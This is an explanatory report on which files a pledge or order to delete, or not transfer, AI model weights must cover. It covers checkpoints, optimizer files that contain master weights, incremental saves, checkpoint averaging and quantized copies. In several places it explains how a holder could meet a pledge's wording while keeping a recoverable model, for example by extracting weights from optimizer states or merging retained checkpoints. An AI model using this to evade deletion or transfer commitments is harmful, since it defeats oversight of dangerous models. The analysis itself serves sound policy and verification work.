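# Which Files a Pledge to Delete or Not Transfer AI Model Weights Must Cover

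## What model weights are and why "delete the weights" is ambiguous

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code that runs them, determine what the model outputs. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model, but if they lose the weights, they must train it again. Promises to give up a model or keep it in one place are therefore usually about the weights. A company may pledge to delete them, a court may order it to do so, and a treaty may forbid its members to transfer them.

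"Delete the weights" is ambiguous because a model can have several sets of weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration included a *Glossary* with its report on powerful AI models whose weights are widely available. Using the language of a 2023 executive order, the *Glossary* defines model weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. It lists several types, including the weights of the pretrained model, those from intermediate checkpoints and those of fine-tuned models. A developer ordered to delete "the weights" could in good faith delete one of these and keep the other two.

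### What training leaves on disk

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, passes its input through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training the weights are random and the output is noise. Training feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and works out for every weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient. The training program then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form the rule is:

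new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. A developer repeats the step many thousands of times, mostly in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of documents. Post-training then turns the result into a model that answers questions and follows instructions.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the model at one moment in training, often spread over many files. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that they lose hours of work instead of weeks if training crashes, and so that they can go back to an earlier version if a later one turns out worse.

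The optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Unlike the rule above, common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients for each weight, and training can't resume smoothly without them. A checkpoint usually contains these averages as well as the weights.

A fine-tuning run trains an existing model further, usually on far less data, to give it a new skill or style. It produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the old one.

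An adapter has a similar effect but takes less computing power to train. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, which change the model's behaviour when loaded with the originals and do nothing without them.

A quantized copy stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding the weights makes them less precise but often has little effect on the model's answers.

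The running example here is an Olmo model with 166.72 billion weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives exact file sizes for it and describes the software that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, uses to train its Olmo models. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which means its layers contain many separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model uses only 8.36 billion weights, about 5 per cent, to process any one token. A holder who wants the whole model must still store every expert, because the next token may go to different ones.

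At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, one copy of the Olmo model takes 333 billion bytes, or about 310 GiB (a GiB, or gibibyte, is 2³⁰ bytes), and would fit on a portable drive. Tao and colleagues took their measurements from a checkpoint at step 10,000 of a training run, not from a finished model, but the number of weights doesn't change during training, so the size doesn't either. Nobody can therefore tell from a file's size how much training went into it.

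Ai2's software saves the same model's weights in its checkpoints only at 32 bits, along with the optimizer's averages, and rebuilds the 16-bit copy each time it loads a checkpoint. A developer who took "delete the weights" literally could therefore erase every 16-bit file, truthfully say that the weights the model runs on were gone, and get them back by loading a checkpoint.

### Deleting a model and not passing it on

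A deletion pledge requires the holder to give up the model entirely, so it fails if even one sufficient copy survives. A sufficient copy is any file or set of files from which someone could restore the model at little cost. If the holder destroys a thousand copies but one usable backup remains, the holder still has the model.

A non-transfer pledge lets the holder keep the model, run it and copy it freely on its own machines. The pledge fails if one sufficient copy reaches someone else, whether through a file sent to a partner, a copy on a customer's server or a theft. How the holder manages its internal copies therefore matters much less than it does under a deletion pledge. But a non-transfer pledge needs a list of covered files just as much, because a holder that guards its 16-bit weights but sends a partner the 4-bit version has handed over the model, or most of it.

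A single leaked copy matters because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a few. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that an adversary with the weights could also strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

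The two pledges also differ in what an outsider can hope to check. With non-transfer, there is at least a place to watch. One approach that Scher and Thiergart (2024) call promising in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to use strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. They propose it for tracking everything a deployed model does, but the security step would also help enforce a non-transfer pledge. *AI Security Priorities* likewise treats hardware that holds weights in custody as a possible basis for verifiable commitments about access, though not a complete solution. Neither scheme helps much once a copy is outside. If a developer shares weights with a small group, Barnett writes, the authorities might still step in to stop them spreading, but verifying that nobody had copied them further would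 be extremely difficult.

For deletion the position is worse, since there is no single boundary to watch and the thing to verify is an absence.

### Why nobody can yet prove a deletion

Barnett points out that developers normally train frontier models with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints along the way. By the time a model is finished, many copies of it have already existed on many chips.

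Using the Olmo software, Tao and colleagues used 128 chips for a 137-billion-parameter relative of the example model, with the experts divided eight ways and the layers four ways. Together, 32 chips hold one full set of weights, so the cluster holds at least four. These working copies are in chip memory and vanish when the power goes off, so a deletion order does not have to cover them as it must cover checkpoints on disk. They matter for Barnett's argument because someone could have taken a copy from any of those chips earlier.

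Barnett doubts that a tamper-proof log of everything that happens to the weights during training would be enough to verify deletion, because an attacker might extract the weights through a side channel, meaning physical traces such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The attacker could be the developer itself, which would find this much easier than an outsider would because the hardware is in its own building. A state that wanted to keep a model it had promised to destroy would be in the same position. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion of weights is "an unsolved problem" and that states worried about a dangerous model would do better to prevent its training than to rely on its destruction. If the model already exists, they would have to monitor the developer's use of its chips, which could come too late if a copy had been moved elsewhere before the monitoring began.

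Barnett reasons about what a determined cheat could do, but reports no attempt to delete a model and check the result. The standard is also demanding, since it assumes rival states, a model capable of catastrophe, and a need for near certainty. A court that can question employees under oath and punish false statements may accept much less certainty. But work on a different problem supports the technical point. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a cryptographic method for proving that a model has "unlearned" particular data. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the owner to one exact set of weights without revealing them, and every later prediction or update must come with a proof that refers to it. This shows which weights are in use, but not whether the older weights have been deleted. The paper leaves their physical deletion out of scope, describing secure deletion as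 a challenging problem in its own right that often requires trusted hardware.

Before an inspector can verify deletion, the pledge has to specify which files must be gone. Even with a perfect log of every file the developer had ever written and everything that had since happened to it, the inspector would still need to know whether the pledge covers the checkpoint from a week before the end of training, the 4-bit copy, or an adapter that is useless without its base model. If the pledge leaves these questions open, a developer can comply with its wording and still have the model, and better verification would only confirm that the developer had complied. Specifying the files, unlike verifying their deletion, does not have to wait for new technology.

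### Measuring how much of the model a file holds

To decide whether a file is a sufficient copy, it is useful to have a number. Recovery cost is the cost of restoring the deleted model's performance from what the holder kept, as a share of the cost of training the model from scratch:

recovery cost = (cost of matching the model, starting from the kept files) ÷ (cost of matching it, starting from nothing)

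It ranges from 0 to 1. It cannot exceed 1 because a holder whose files are no help can ignore them and start from scratch. The definition requires the same performance rather than identical weights, because repeating the final weeks of training would probably produce slightly different weights and an equally good model.

Suppose the developer of the Olmo model has promised to delete it. If the developer has kept an exact copy, the recovery cost is almost 0, because moving 310 GiB over a one-gigabit connection takes about 45 minutes and no training is needed. If it has kept a checkpoint with a tenth of the training left, the recovery cost is about 0.1, assuming that every part of the run costs the same and that the developer still has the data and code to finish it. If it has kept only an unrelated file, such as the weights of a small weather model, the recovery cost is 1, because the developer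 has to repeat all of the training.

Real training runs do not divide so neatly. Few developers publish the figures, but Ai2 does. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on an earlier family of models, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 chips and cost roughly $2.75 million. Pretraining and its related stages took 47 days, and post-training took nine. Someone who kept only the checkpoint from the end of pretraining would have to redo the nine days of post-training, at a recovery cost of about 0.16 of the full run, or roughly $440,000.

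That figure is probably too high. Ai2 spent part of the nine days searching for good settings, including training with four learning rates side by side, and lost at least a day to unstable runs. A developer restoring its own model would already know which settings worked best. Ai2 later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension used about 8 per cent as many chip-days as all the work before it. A hypothetical order to delete only Olmo 3.1 Think would therefore leave the holder with a recovery cost of around 0.08, because the holder could keep Olmo 3 Think, which has a different name and which most people would call a different model.

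Recovery cost also depends on the unit used to measure it. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents a cheaper model, which took about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000 to train. The stages after pretraining used 18,000 of those hours, so the last pretraining checkpoint has a recovery cost of about 0.07. Measured in arithmetic operations, it is about half that, because the later stages use the chips less efficiently. The chips ran at 21 per cent of peak speed in pretraining but only 8 per cent in mid-training. Differences of this size would make recovery cost awkward as a test in court, but they hardly matter for sorting files, which mainly requires telling values near 0 from values near 1.

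*AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a recovery cost of 0.1 means tens of millions. Most thieves could not pay that, but a large company or a government could. The sum also falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If the savings apply equally to finishing an old run and starting a new one, the ratio stays the same but the dollar cost falls, and many people may be able to afford to complete a half-trained checkpoint in two or three years that nobody could afford to complete this year.

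## Training checkpoints and optimizer files

A checkpoint of the Olmo example model takes up 1,863 GiB, six times as much as the 16-bit weights used to run the model. Much of the difference is numbers that only the optimizer uses. Most of these are useful only for training, but one set is a more precise copy of the model's weights.

### What Adam stores for each weight

Developers train most large language models with an optimizer called Adam, or with its close variant AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, known as moments. The first moment, m, averages the recent gradients, and the second, v, averages their squares. At each step the training program computes a new gradient g for the weight and then updates all three numbers:

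m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradients have had the same sign for a while, m is about as large as √v and the weight moves by roughly the full learning rate. If the sign keeps flipping, the gradients cancel in m but not in v, and the weight hardly moves. (The full algorithm also corrects the averages during the first steps, and AdamW shrinks the weights slightly each time.)

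These moves are small. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 120 billion parameters, gives a peak learning rate of 0.00045. In the most common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that should rise by 0.00045 would round back to 1. Training software therefore applies the updates to a 32-bit copy, called the master weights, and makes a rounded copy for the heavy computation.

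Adam thus needs three 32-bit numbers per weight, at four bytes each. Tao and colleagues list what this comes to in the Olmo checkpoint:

| Saved item | Bytes per weight | Size in the Olmo example |
|---|---|---|
| Master weights | 4 | 621.1 GiB |
| First moment | 4 | 621.1 GiB |
| Second moment | 4 | 621.1 GiB |
| Counters, settings, position in the training data | almost 0 | about 0.04 GiB |
| Total | 12 | 1,863.3 GiB |

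*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster way of saving checkpoints, counts 14 bytes per parameter rather than 12 because it includes two bytes for the 16-bit copy of the model. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly says a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The 12-byte and 14-byte counts are both right, for different software. Ai2 rebuilds the 16-bit copy when it loads a checkpoint, while other developers save the copy so that they can run the model immediately. Saving it for the Olmo model would add 310 GiB. A 14-byte checkpoint contains two copies of the model, so deleting only one leaves the other.

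The last 0.04 GiB contains information useful for continuing the run, including the step count, the state of the random-number generator and a record of which training data comes next. Ai2 also labels every saved piece with its place in the complete array, so that a cluster with a different number or arrangement of chips can load the checkpoint. These labels would also help anyone who received the files in breach of a pledge to load them on their own cluster.

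### An optimizer file can contain the model

The master weights are often stored in a file whose name suggests that it holds something else. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, counted the files in checkpoints of Llama 2 models that they trained with DeepSpeed, an open-source training library from Microsoft. The checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model had 140 parameter files totaling 13 GB of 16-bit numbers and eight optimizer files totaling 82 GB of 32-bit numbers. The optimizer's two moments alone would need about 56 GB. Adding the master weights brings the total to about 84 GB, so the optimizer files must contain them too.

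An engineer acting in good faith might well delete the 140 parameter files but leave the eight optimizer files, which hold a more precise copy of the weights.

A single command can extract a model's weights from a DeepSpeed training checkpoint. DeepSpeed's documentation page *Model Checkpointing* describes a routine for extracting 32-bit weights "from the saved ZeRO checkpoint's optimizer states". (ZeRO is DeepSpeed's method of dividing the data structures used in training, including the optimizer's numbers, among many chips.) The extracted weights load without DeepSpeed, and the page gives sharing them or submitting them to a model hub as a typical use. DeepSpeed also puts a copy of a script for this extraction in the checkpoint folder, so anyone who keeps the folder also has the tool.

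The routine loads all the optimizer files and immediately discards the two moments. It joins the pieces of the master weights into long rows of numbers. It uses the separate model-state file, which lists the name and shape of every array, to cut those rows into the model's arrays. It also takes buffers and any frozen weights from that file. Buffers are small arrays that the optimizer doesn't adjust, and frozen weights are those the training run left unchanged.

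If the holder has deleted the model-state file, the script stops with an error. This is a weak safeguard, because the parameter names and shapes follow from the model's architecture. Anyone with the training code and its settings can create an empty copy of the model and read them from it. The optimizer files don't contain frozen weights, however. If a run froze most of the model and trained only a small part, these files hold the master weights of that part alone, and the rest must come from elsewhere.

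### What the moments reveal without the master weights

If the developer of the Olmo model deleted the master weights and every 16-bit copy but kept both moments (1,242 GiB of data), it would have a record of how the weights were changing but not of their values. The moments also mainly reflect recent gradients. With the constants NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95), a gradient from 100 steps ago counts less than 1 per cent as much as the newest one, even in the slower of the two averages. That run took about a million steps, so its final moments describe roughly the last ten-thousandth of it.

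The shapes of the optimizer's moments reveal the model's architecture, and the moments may also show which parts of the network have stopped working. NVIDIA found that by the end of pretraining, 7 per cent of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero, apparently in channels whose weights had shrunk towards zero. In principle, someone who also had the training data could search for weights that would have produced the recorded gradients, since the moments supply two known numbers for each unknown weight. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for a large model, and a search over billions of unknowns looks harder than training the model again. The recovery cost of the moments alone is therefore probably close to 1.

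A holder of the weights loses little by lacking the moments, which are running averages kept by the optimizer. Sun and colleagues warn that leaving them out of a checkpoint can cause spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, but the averages recover within about a hundred steps, and a developer can keep the learning rate low until they do. The moments are not needed to run the model. A pledge could exempt them without much harm, but it could not safely exempt "optimizer files", because those usually hold the master weights as well.

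### Checkpoints assembled from different dates

So far, "checkpoint" has meant a complete set of files saved at one moment. Some newer systems save only what has changed since the previous save, because writing 2 trillion bytes to disk is slow.

*BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores one complete base checkpoint and then, for later steps, only the difference from it. When GPT-2 Medium, a small, early language model, was trained this way, only about 15 per cent of the 16-bit weights changed between steps 500 and 501, presumably because most updates were too small to reach the next 16-bit value. BitSnap writes one bit per weight to mark whether it changed, and two bytes for each weight that did. For n weights of which c changed, the file takes n/8 + 2c bytes instead of 2n, which at 15 per cent is nearly five times smaller. At that rate, a difference file for the Olmo model would take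 about 71 GB instead of 333 GB. The file is useless without the base checkpoint, but together they give the later weights exactly.

Han and colleagues use a similar method with more layers of storage. Their system keeps frequent incremental updates in the memory of each machine and a neighbouring one, and occasionally saves a complete checkpoint to permanent remote storage. After a failure, it loads the last complete checkpoint and replays the updates in order, usually tens to hundreds of them. The updates in memory disappear quickly, so a deletion pledge mainly has to cover the complete checkpoints. If someone erased the latest complete checkpoint but left the previous one, only a short stretch of training would be lost.

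Layer-wise saving goes further, because it may leave no complete recent checkpoint. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that built LLMTailor, describes a system that saves each layer on its own schedule. The system adds up how far a layer's weights have moved since it last saved that layer, and writes the layer and its optimizer state to disk once the total passes a threshold. In the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, it saved most layers about every 200 steps. It saves a layer that hardly moves after 1,000 steps anyway. To recover, the system combines the newest saved version of every layer into one model.

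The assembled model works, even though its layers come from different training steps and that combination never existed during training. Training loss after a restart differed by at most 0.54 per cent from that of an uninterrupted run. The earlier LLMTailor experiments used a cruder method that worked nearly as well. They took the odd-numbered layers from one checkpoint and the even-numbered layers from the next, then finished the training run. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.89 after this treatment and 73.14 without it, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.03 against 60.00. Saving half of the middle layers only a fifth as often lowered Qwen's score to 71.64.

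These experiments all involved further training of finished models, whose weights change slowly, and the researchers tested the LLMTailor models only after more training, which may have corrected mismatches between the combined layers. Layers saved far apart in the early weeks of pretraining would probably work together much less well. Still, an inspector who looks for a folder with one date and a complete set of layers could miss a sufficient copy spread over dozens of folders. A pledge has to cover such sets of files as well as single files.

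### What the end of training adds

A developer may comply fully for the final checkpoint but keep one from a month earlier. How much of the final model's capability the developer retains depends on how the model improved over time. That improvement is uneven. Loss, the measure of a model's error in predicting text, falls steeply at the start of pretraining and then more and more slowly. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in the weights of a range of models they trained at ByteDance. The weights changed a great deal early on and later settled down.

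The last stretch of pretraining may add very little to a model's performance. To test some new training data, NVIDIA took a checkpoint of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, at 24.9 trillion tokens, 99.6 per cent of the way through pretraining, and trained it on another 100 billion. Its score rose from 77.22 to 77.51 on MMLU and from 74.8 to 75.2 on a programming test. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it rose from 53.3 to 56.7 per cent, which is one more problem solved. NVIDIA had designed part of the data to resemble MMLU questions, so ordinary data would probably have added even less. Somebody with the 99.6 per cent checkpoint could use it in place of the finished base model for nearly every purpose.

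Earlier checkpoints are harder to assess because many developers change both the learning rate and the data mixture near the end of training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rose over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed constant until 20 trillion, and then fell to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion. At 20 trillion tokens, NVIDIA also switched to a mixture with more high-quality text. A checkpoint from 79 per cent of the way through has benefited from neither change, so it will score worse than its share of the training suggests.

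The decay helps because a high learning rate changes the weights in large steps, which makes them bounce. Researchers often picture the loss as a long, gently sloping valley between steep walls. With large steps, the weights jump from wall to wall while drifting slowly down the valley. Smaller steps let them settle on the floor, where the loss is lower.

### What averaging recovers

Averaging several checkpoints, which researchers in this area call merging, is another way to reach the valley floor, and it needs no training. If the checkpoints lie on both sides of the floor, their average lies near it. A program reads the same weight from each checkpoint, takes the mean and writes it to a new file.

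Merging checkpoints takes little work and yields large gains. Li and colleagues merged checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model from the phase with a constant learning rate, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 54.3 to 61.6. A 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.1 to 36.6. They then split a run of the smaller model in two at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on another 250 billion, one with a decaying learning rate and one with a constant rate. Merged checkpoints from the constant branch were clearly better than the decayed model at first and about equal to it later. In NVIDIA's run, the best merge beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points, averaged over 12 tests, for as long as the rate stayed constant. The gap narrowed during the decay. The decay therefore probably adds about 2 to 4 points to that model's average score, and someone who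 holds the constant-phase checkpoints can get most of that gain by averaging them, without running the decay.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *WSM* why averaging checkpoints has nearly the same effect as lowering the learning rate during training. In a series of four checkpoints, each one after the first equals the previous checkpoint plus a new batch of updates. The first batch is in three of the four checkpoints, so averaging them scales it to three quarters of its size. The second batch is scaled to half and the third to a quarter. A steadily falling learning rate would have scaled the same updates in the same way. Giving the checkpoints unequal shares in the average can imitate other decay curves. The match is only approximate, because smaller steps during training would have led to different weights and therefore different gradients.

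In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues started from a checkpoint of a 16-billion-parameter model that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Training on another 400 billion tokens with a normal learning-rate decay brought its average score to 62.67. Training on the same 400 billion tokens at a constant rate and then merging checkpoints by averaging their weights brought it to 63.95, and the advantage persisted after fine-tuning. NVIDIA reproduced such gains on a smaller model when merging imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens, but at 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens merging was no better than an actual decay. Merging can therefore replace a short decay, but it is less clear that it can replace a long one.

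Keeping training checkpoints can also let a developer recover a deleted model. The base model that NVIDIA chose for post-training was a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens of training. At one checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, the merge used about 20 checkpoints. A developer who deleted that base model but kept those checkpoints could recompute it, almost to the last digit, in the time it takes to read the files.

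Deleting some of the checkpoints helps only a little. Li and colleagues found that merging three instead of 15 lowered the score by less than one point. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extra-Merge* that a holder can even produce a model slightly better than the last checkpoint saved. They merged late checkpoints into a series of models that lay almost on a straight line, with a single direction accounting for over 94 per cent of the variation between them. They then moved the weights further along that line in small steps, measuring the loss after each and continuing for as long as the result beat the starting point. This lowered the loss without further training in models of up to 2 billion parameters. It also raised test scores for Pythia-12B, whose developers have published its intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can do this with files they didn't make. The method looks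 useful for a small gain at the end of a training run, but there is no sign that it could make up for a missing third of the run.

### Recovery cost at 50, 90 and 99 per cent

These results allow a rough estimate of what an old checkpoint is worth. If the holder continues the original run and every token costs the same, the earlier figures for Olmo 3 Think's pretraining and post-training give:

| Share of pretraining done | Recovery cost, base model | Recovery cost, finished model | Cost in dollars, finished model |
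|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.58 | $1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.24 | $670,000 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.17 | $465,000 |

Averaging checkpoints changes the middle column of the table most. At 99 per cent, a merge of the last few checkpoints probably matches the finished base model, so the estimate falls from 0.01 to practically 0. At 90 per cent, the estimate depends on the schedule. Li and colleagues found that merges from early in the decay phase did about as well as the model at the end of it, and sometimes better in their larger models, which would bring the estimate close to 0. With a decay as long as NVIDIA's, the holder might still need most of the 0.1. At 50 per cent, averaging improves the score a little but cannot replace training on the other half of the data, so the estimate stays near 0.5.

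A holder could also train on a few hundred billion tokens of the best data and then merge checkpoints, rather than repeat the rest of the original run. Tian and colleagues used 400 billion tokens for this, less than 4 per cent of their whole run. For Nemotron 3 Super, which had 5 trillion tokens of decay, the same amount would be 1.6 per cent of the whole run. Nobody seems to have tested whether the result would match a model that had the full decay, and NVIDIA presumably had reasons for choosing the longer version. But the 0.2 that simple counting gives for a checkpoint from 80 per cent of the way through is probably an upper limit, and a holder willing to accept a slightly weaker model could use far less compute.

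Recovering the finished model from a pretraining checkpoint requires repeating post-training, so the recovery cost is at least 0.16 for Olmo 3 Think. A checkpoint from the last day of post-training has a recovery cost of about 0.02 at most. Checkpoints from within post-training are therefore the most valuable ones to keep, and a pledge that covers only "pretraining checkpoints" leaves them out.

Recovery cost is an incomplete measure here too, because it covers the expense of fully matching the deleted model, and a half-trained model may already do most of what worried people about the finished one. Parties to a treaty that aims to remove a dangerous capability will want to know whether the old checkpoint has that capability now, and a recovery cost of 0.5 doesn't show this. The figure is more useful to a court that wants a company to give up the benefit of a training run.

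Covering every checkpoint of the run and then arguing about exceptions is simpler than setting a safe cut-off. Developers could easily apply a rule that required them to delete only the checkpoints from, say, the last 10 per cent of training. But if the learning-rate decay was short, they could average the remaining checkpoints into something close to the finished model, so a safe cut-off would have to come much earlier.

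### Why developers keep old checkpoints

Developers will ask for exceptions, some with stronger reasons than others. They originally saved checkpoints so that they could resume training after a crash. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every 2.8 hours, and Han and colleagues class 419 of them as unexpected failures. But developers need a checkpoint for crash recovery only until a newer one is safely on disk, and they need none for this purpose once the run ends.

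Some failures show up late, such as loss spikes, in which the model's predictions suddenly get much worse. If they don't recover, the developer has to return to a point before the trouble began. Li and colleagues caused such a collapse in a small model by setting the learning rate far too high, then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and restarted training from the result. The new run continued past the point of failure without trouble. A developer that wants this option has to keep checkpoints for longer than crash recovery requires, though again only until the run ends.

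Other uses of checkpoints can continue indefinitely. Tian and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to extend training after the learning rate has begun to decay must return to a checkpoint from before the decay. The last checkpoint of the constant phase is therefore the natural starting point for the next version of the model, and a developer has good commercial reasons to keep it for years. Maurya and colleagues also mention merging and research into how models develop during training.

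The most awkward reason is unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a finished model. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) introduces a method called Model State Arithmetic that cannot work without an old checkpoint. The developer takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data, trains it briefly on that data alone, and records how the weights change. This change is the forget vector. The developer then subtracts a multiple of it from the finished model:

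new weights = finished weights − α × forget vector

An optional second term adds back a similar vector for data the model should retain. The researchers tested this approach on three standard unlearning benchmarks. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*, the method removed the targeted information while preserving the models' reasoning and conversational performance.

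A privacy regulator might therefore want a developer to keep old checkpoints so that it can honour requests to remove personal data, while a court wants the same files deleted. The conflict disappears if the order covers every model from the run, because no model is left to correct. It remains if the developer must delete one model but may keep another trained from the same checkpoint. The Maryland team found, however, that the method still worked with checkpoints from very early in training, so a developer could keep one from 5 per cent of the way through pretraining and delete all the later ones. On Olmo 3 Think's figures, that checkpoint would have a recovery cost of about 0.96, so keeping it would do very little to help recover the deleted model.

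## Quantized and pruned copies

A quantized or pruned copy is made from the finished model, unlike an old checkpoint, which was saved before training ended. The copy is smaller than the original but somewhat less accurate. Most 8-bit and 4-bit copies lose so little accuracy that they can do the same work as the original. Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the method and the model's size.

### How quantization works

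A quantization program goes through the model's arrays in small groups, commonly of 128 weights. In each group it finds the smallest and largest weight and divides the range between them into equal steps. With N bits it can label 2ᴺ levels, which is 16 levels at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits. The size of one step is the scale, s. The program also picks a whole number called the zero point, z, which shifts the labels so that they start at 0. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, use this rule:

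code = round(weight ÷ s) + z, limited to the range 0 to 2ᴺ − 1

restored weight = s × (code − z)

The file holds the codes, plus a scale and a zero point for each group. When the model runs, the software uses the second line to turn the codes back into usable weights.

A group of four weights might range from −0.88 to 0.62, a span of 1.50. At 4 bits, 15 steps cover the range, so the step size s is 0.1 and the zero point z is 9. At 2 bits, only three steps cover it, so s is 0.5 and z is 2.

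| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | 2-bit code | Restored from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 15 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| −0.33 | 6 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 |
| −0.88 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.0 |

The largest error is 0.03 at 4 bits and 0.17 at 2 bits. Nobody can undo the rounding from the file alone, because an original weight of 0.58 would also round to 0.6. But recovery cost measures what it takes to restore the same performance, which doesn't require identical weights.

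At 4 bits, the 166.72 billion weights of the Olmo example take 83.4 billion bytes, or about 78 GiB. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 2.4 GiB. The whole copy is about a quarter the size of the 16-bit model and would transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under 12 minutes.

Making such a copy takes little time or skill. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares 13 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and gives conversion times of 27 to 43 seconds each. One popular 4-bit version is 4,685 MiB, down from 15,317 MiB for the original. In *CompressionBench* (2026), AI coding agents compressed Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model with 27 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was about 3 per cent higher in their 4-bit versions than in the original, and 13 per cent higher in a plain 3-bit version.

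The simplest programs round every weight separately. Better ones, such as the widely used GPTQ, run sample text through the model and choose the codes so that each layer's output stays close to what it was. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that give each weight its own code had stopped improving in accuracy at 3 to 4 bits per weight, while newer ones that encode several weights together lose much less accuracy at 2 to 3 bits but are harder to implement. A developer can also use quantization-aware training, which continues training the model during rounding so that the weights adapt, but this takes more computation than the other methods.

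### What a copy loses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually reduces its performance too little to matter. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on tasks with very long inputs or long answers (*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, 2025). Two 8-bit methods lowered the average score by less than one percentage point.

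Three 4-bit methods lowered the average score by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, but some individual losses were much larger. On a test that asks a model to find facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with the weakest 4-bit method. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with that method. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't show how good a copy is.

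Newer large models seem to tolerate 4 bits better. NVIDIA's *GLM 5.1 NVFP4* compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of GLM-5.1, a large Chinese open model. The 4-bit version scored 85.02 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 85.61 for the 8-bit version, and 66.75 against 67.25 on a long-context test. It scored slightly higher on scientific programming, 47.34 against 47.14, and the same on AIME 2026.

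A 4-bit copy may still behave differently from the original. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy but use tools differently and fail in different ways. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found that quantized models often write longer chains of reasoning before they answer. For Qwen3-30B, quantized to 4 bits with the GPTQ method, the increase was only 3.7 per cent. But the much smaller Qwen3-4B wrote nearly four times as much at 3 bits with AWQ, another common method, and its average score on reasoning and coding fell from 72.5 to 45.7. With GPTQ at 3 bits, it scored 67.1.

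Long programming jobs are a harder test, because an agent can take 150 steps and an early mistake affects everything after it. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) compressed Qwen3.8-27B for this kind of work. Kim had the original model do programming tasks, then chose the codes and the number of bits for each part of the model so that the copy would predict the original's words as closely as possible. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming jobs, the original solved 44, the 3-bit copy 47 and the 2.5-bit copy 46, differences well within chance. The 2-bit copy solved 33.

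The 2.5-bit file is 8.4 GB, small enough for many home graphics cards. The original is 55.6 GB, including some parts for handling images that the small file leaves out.

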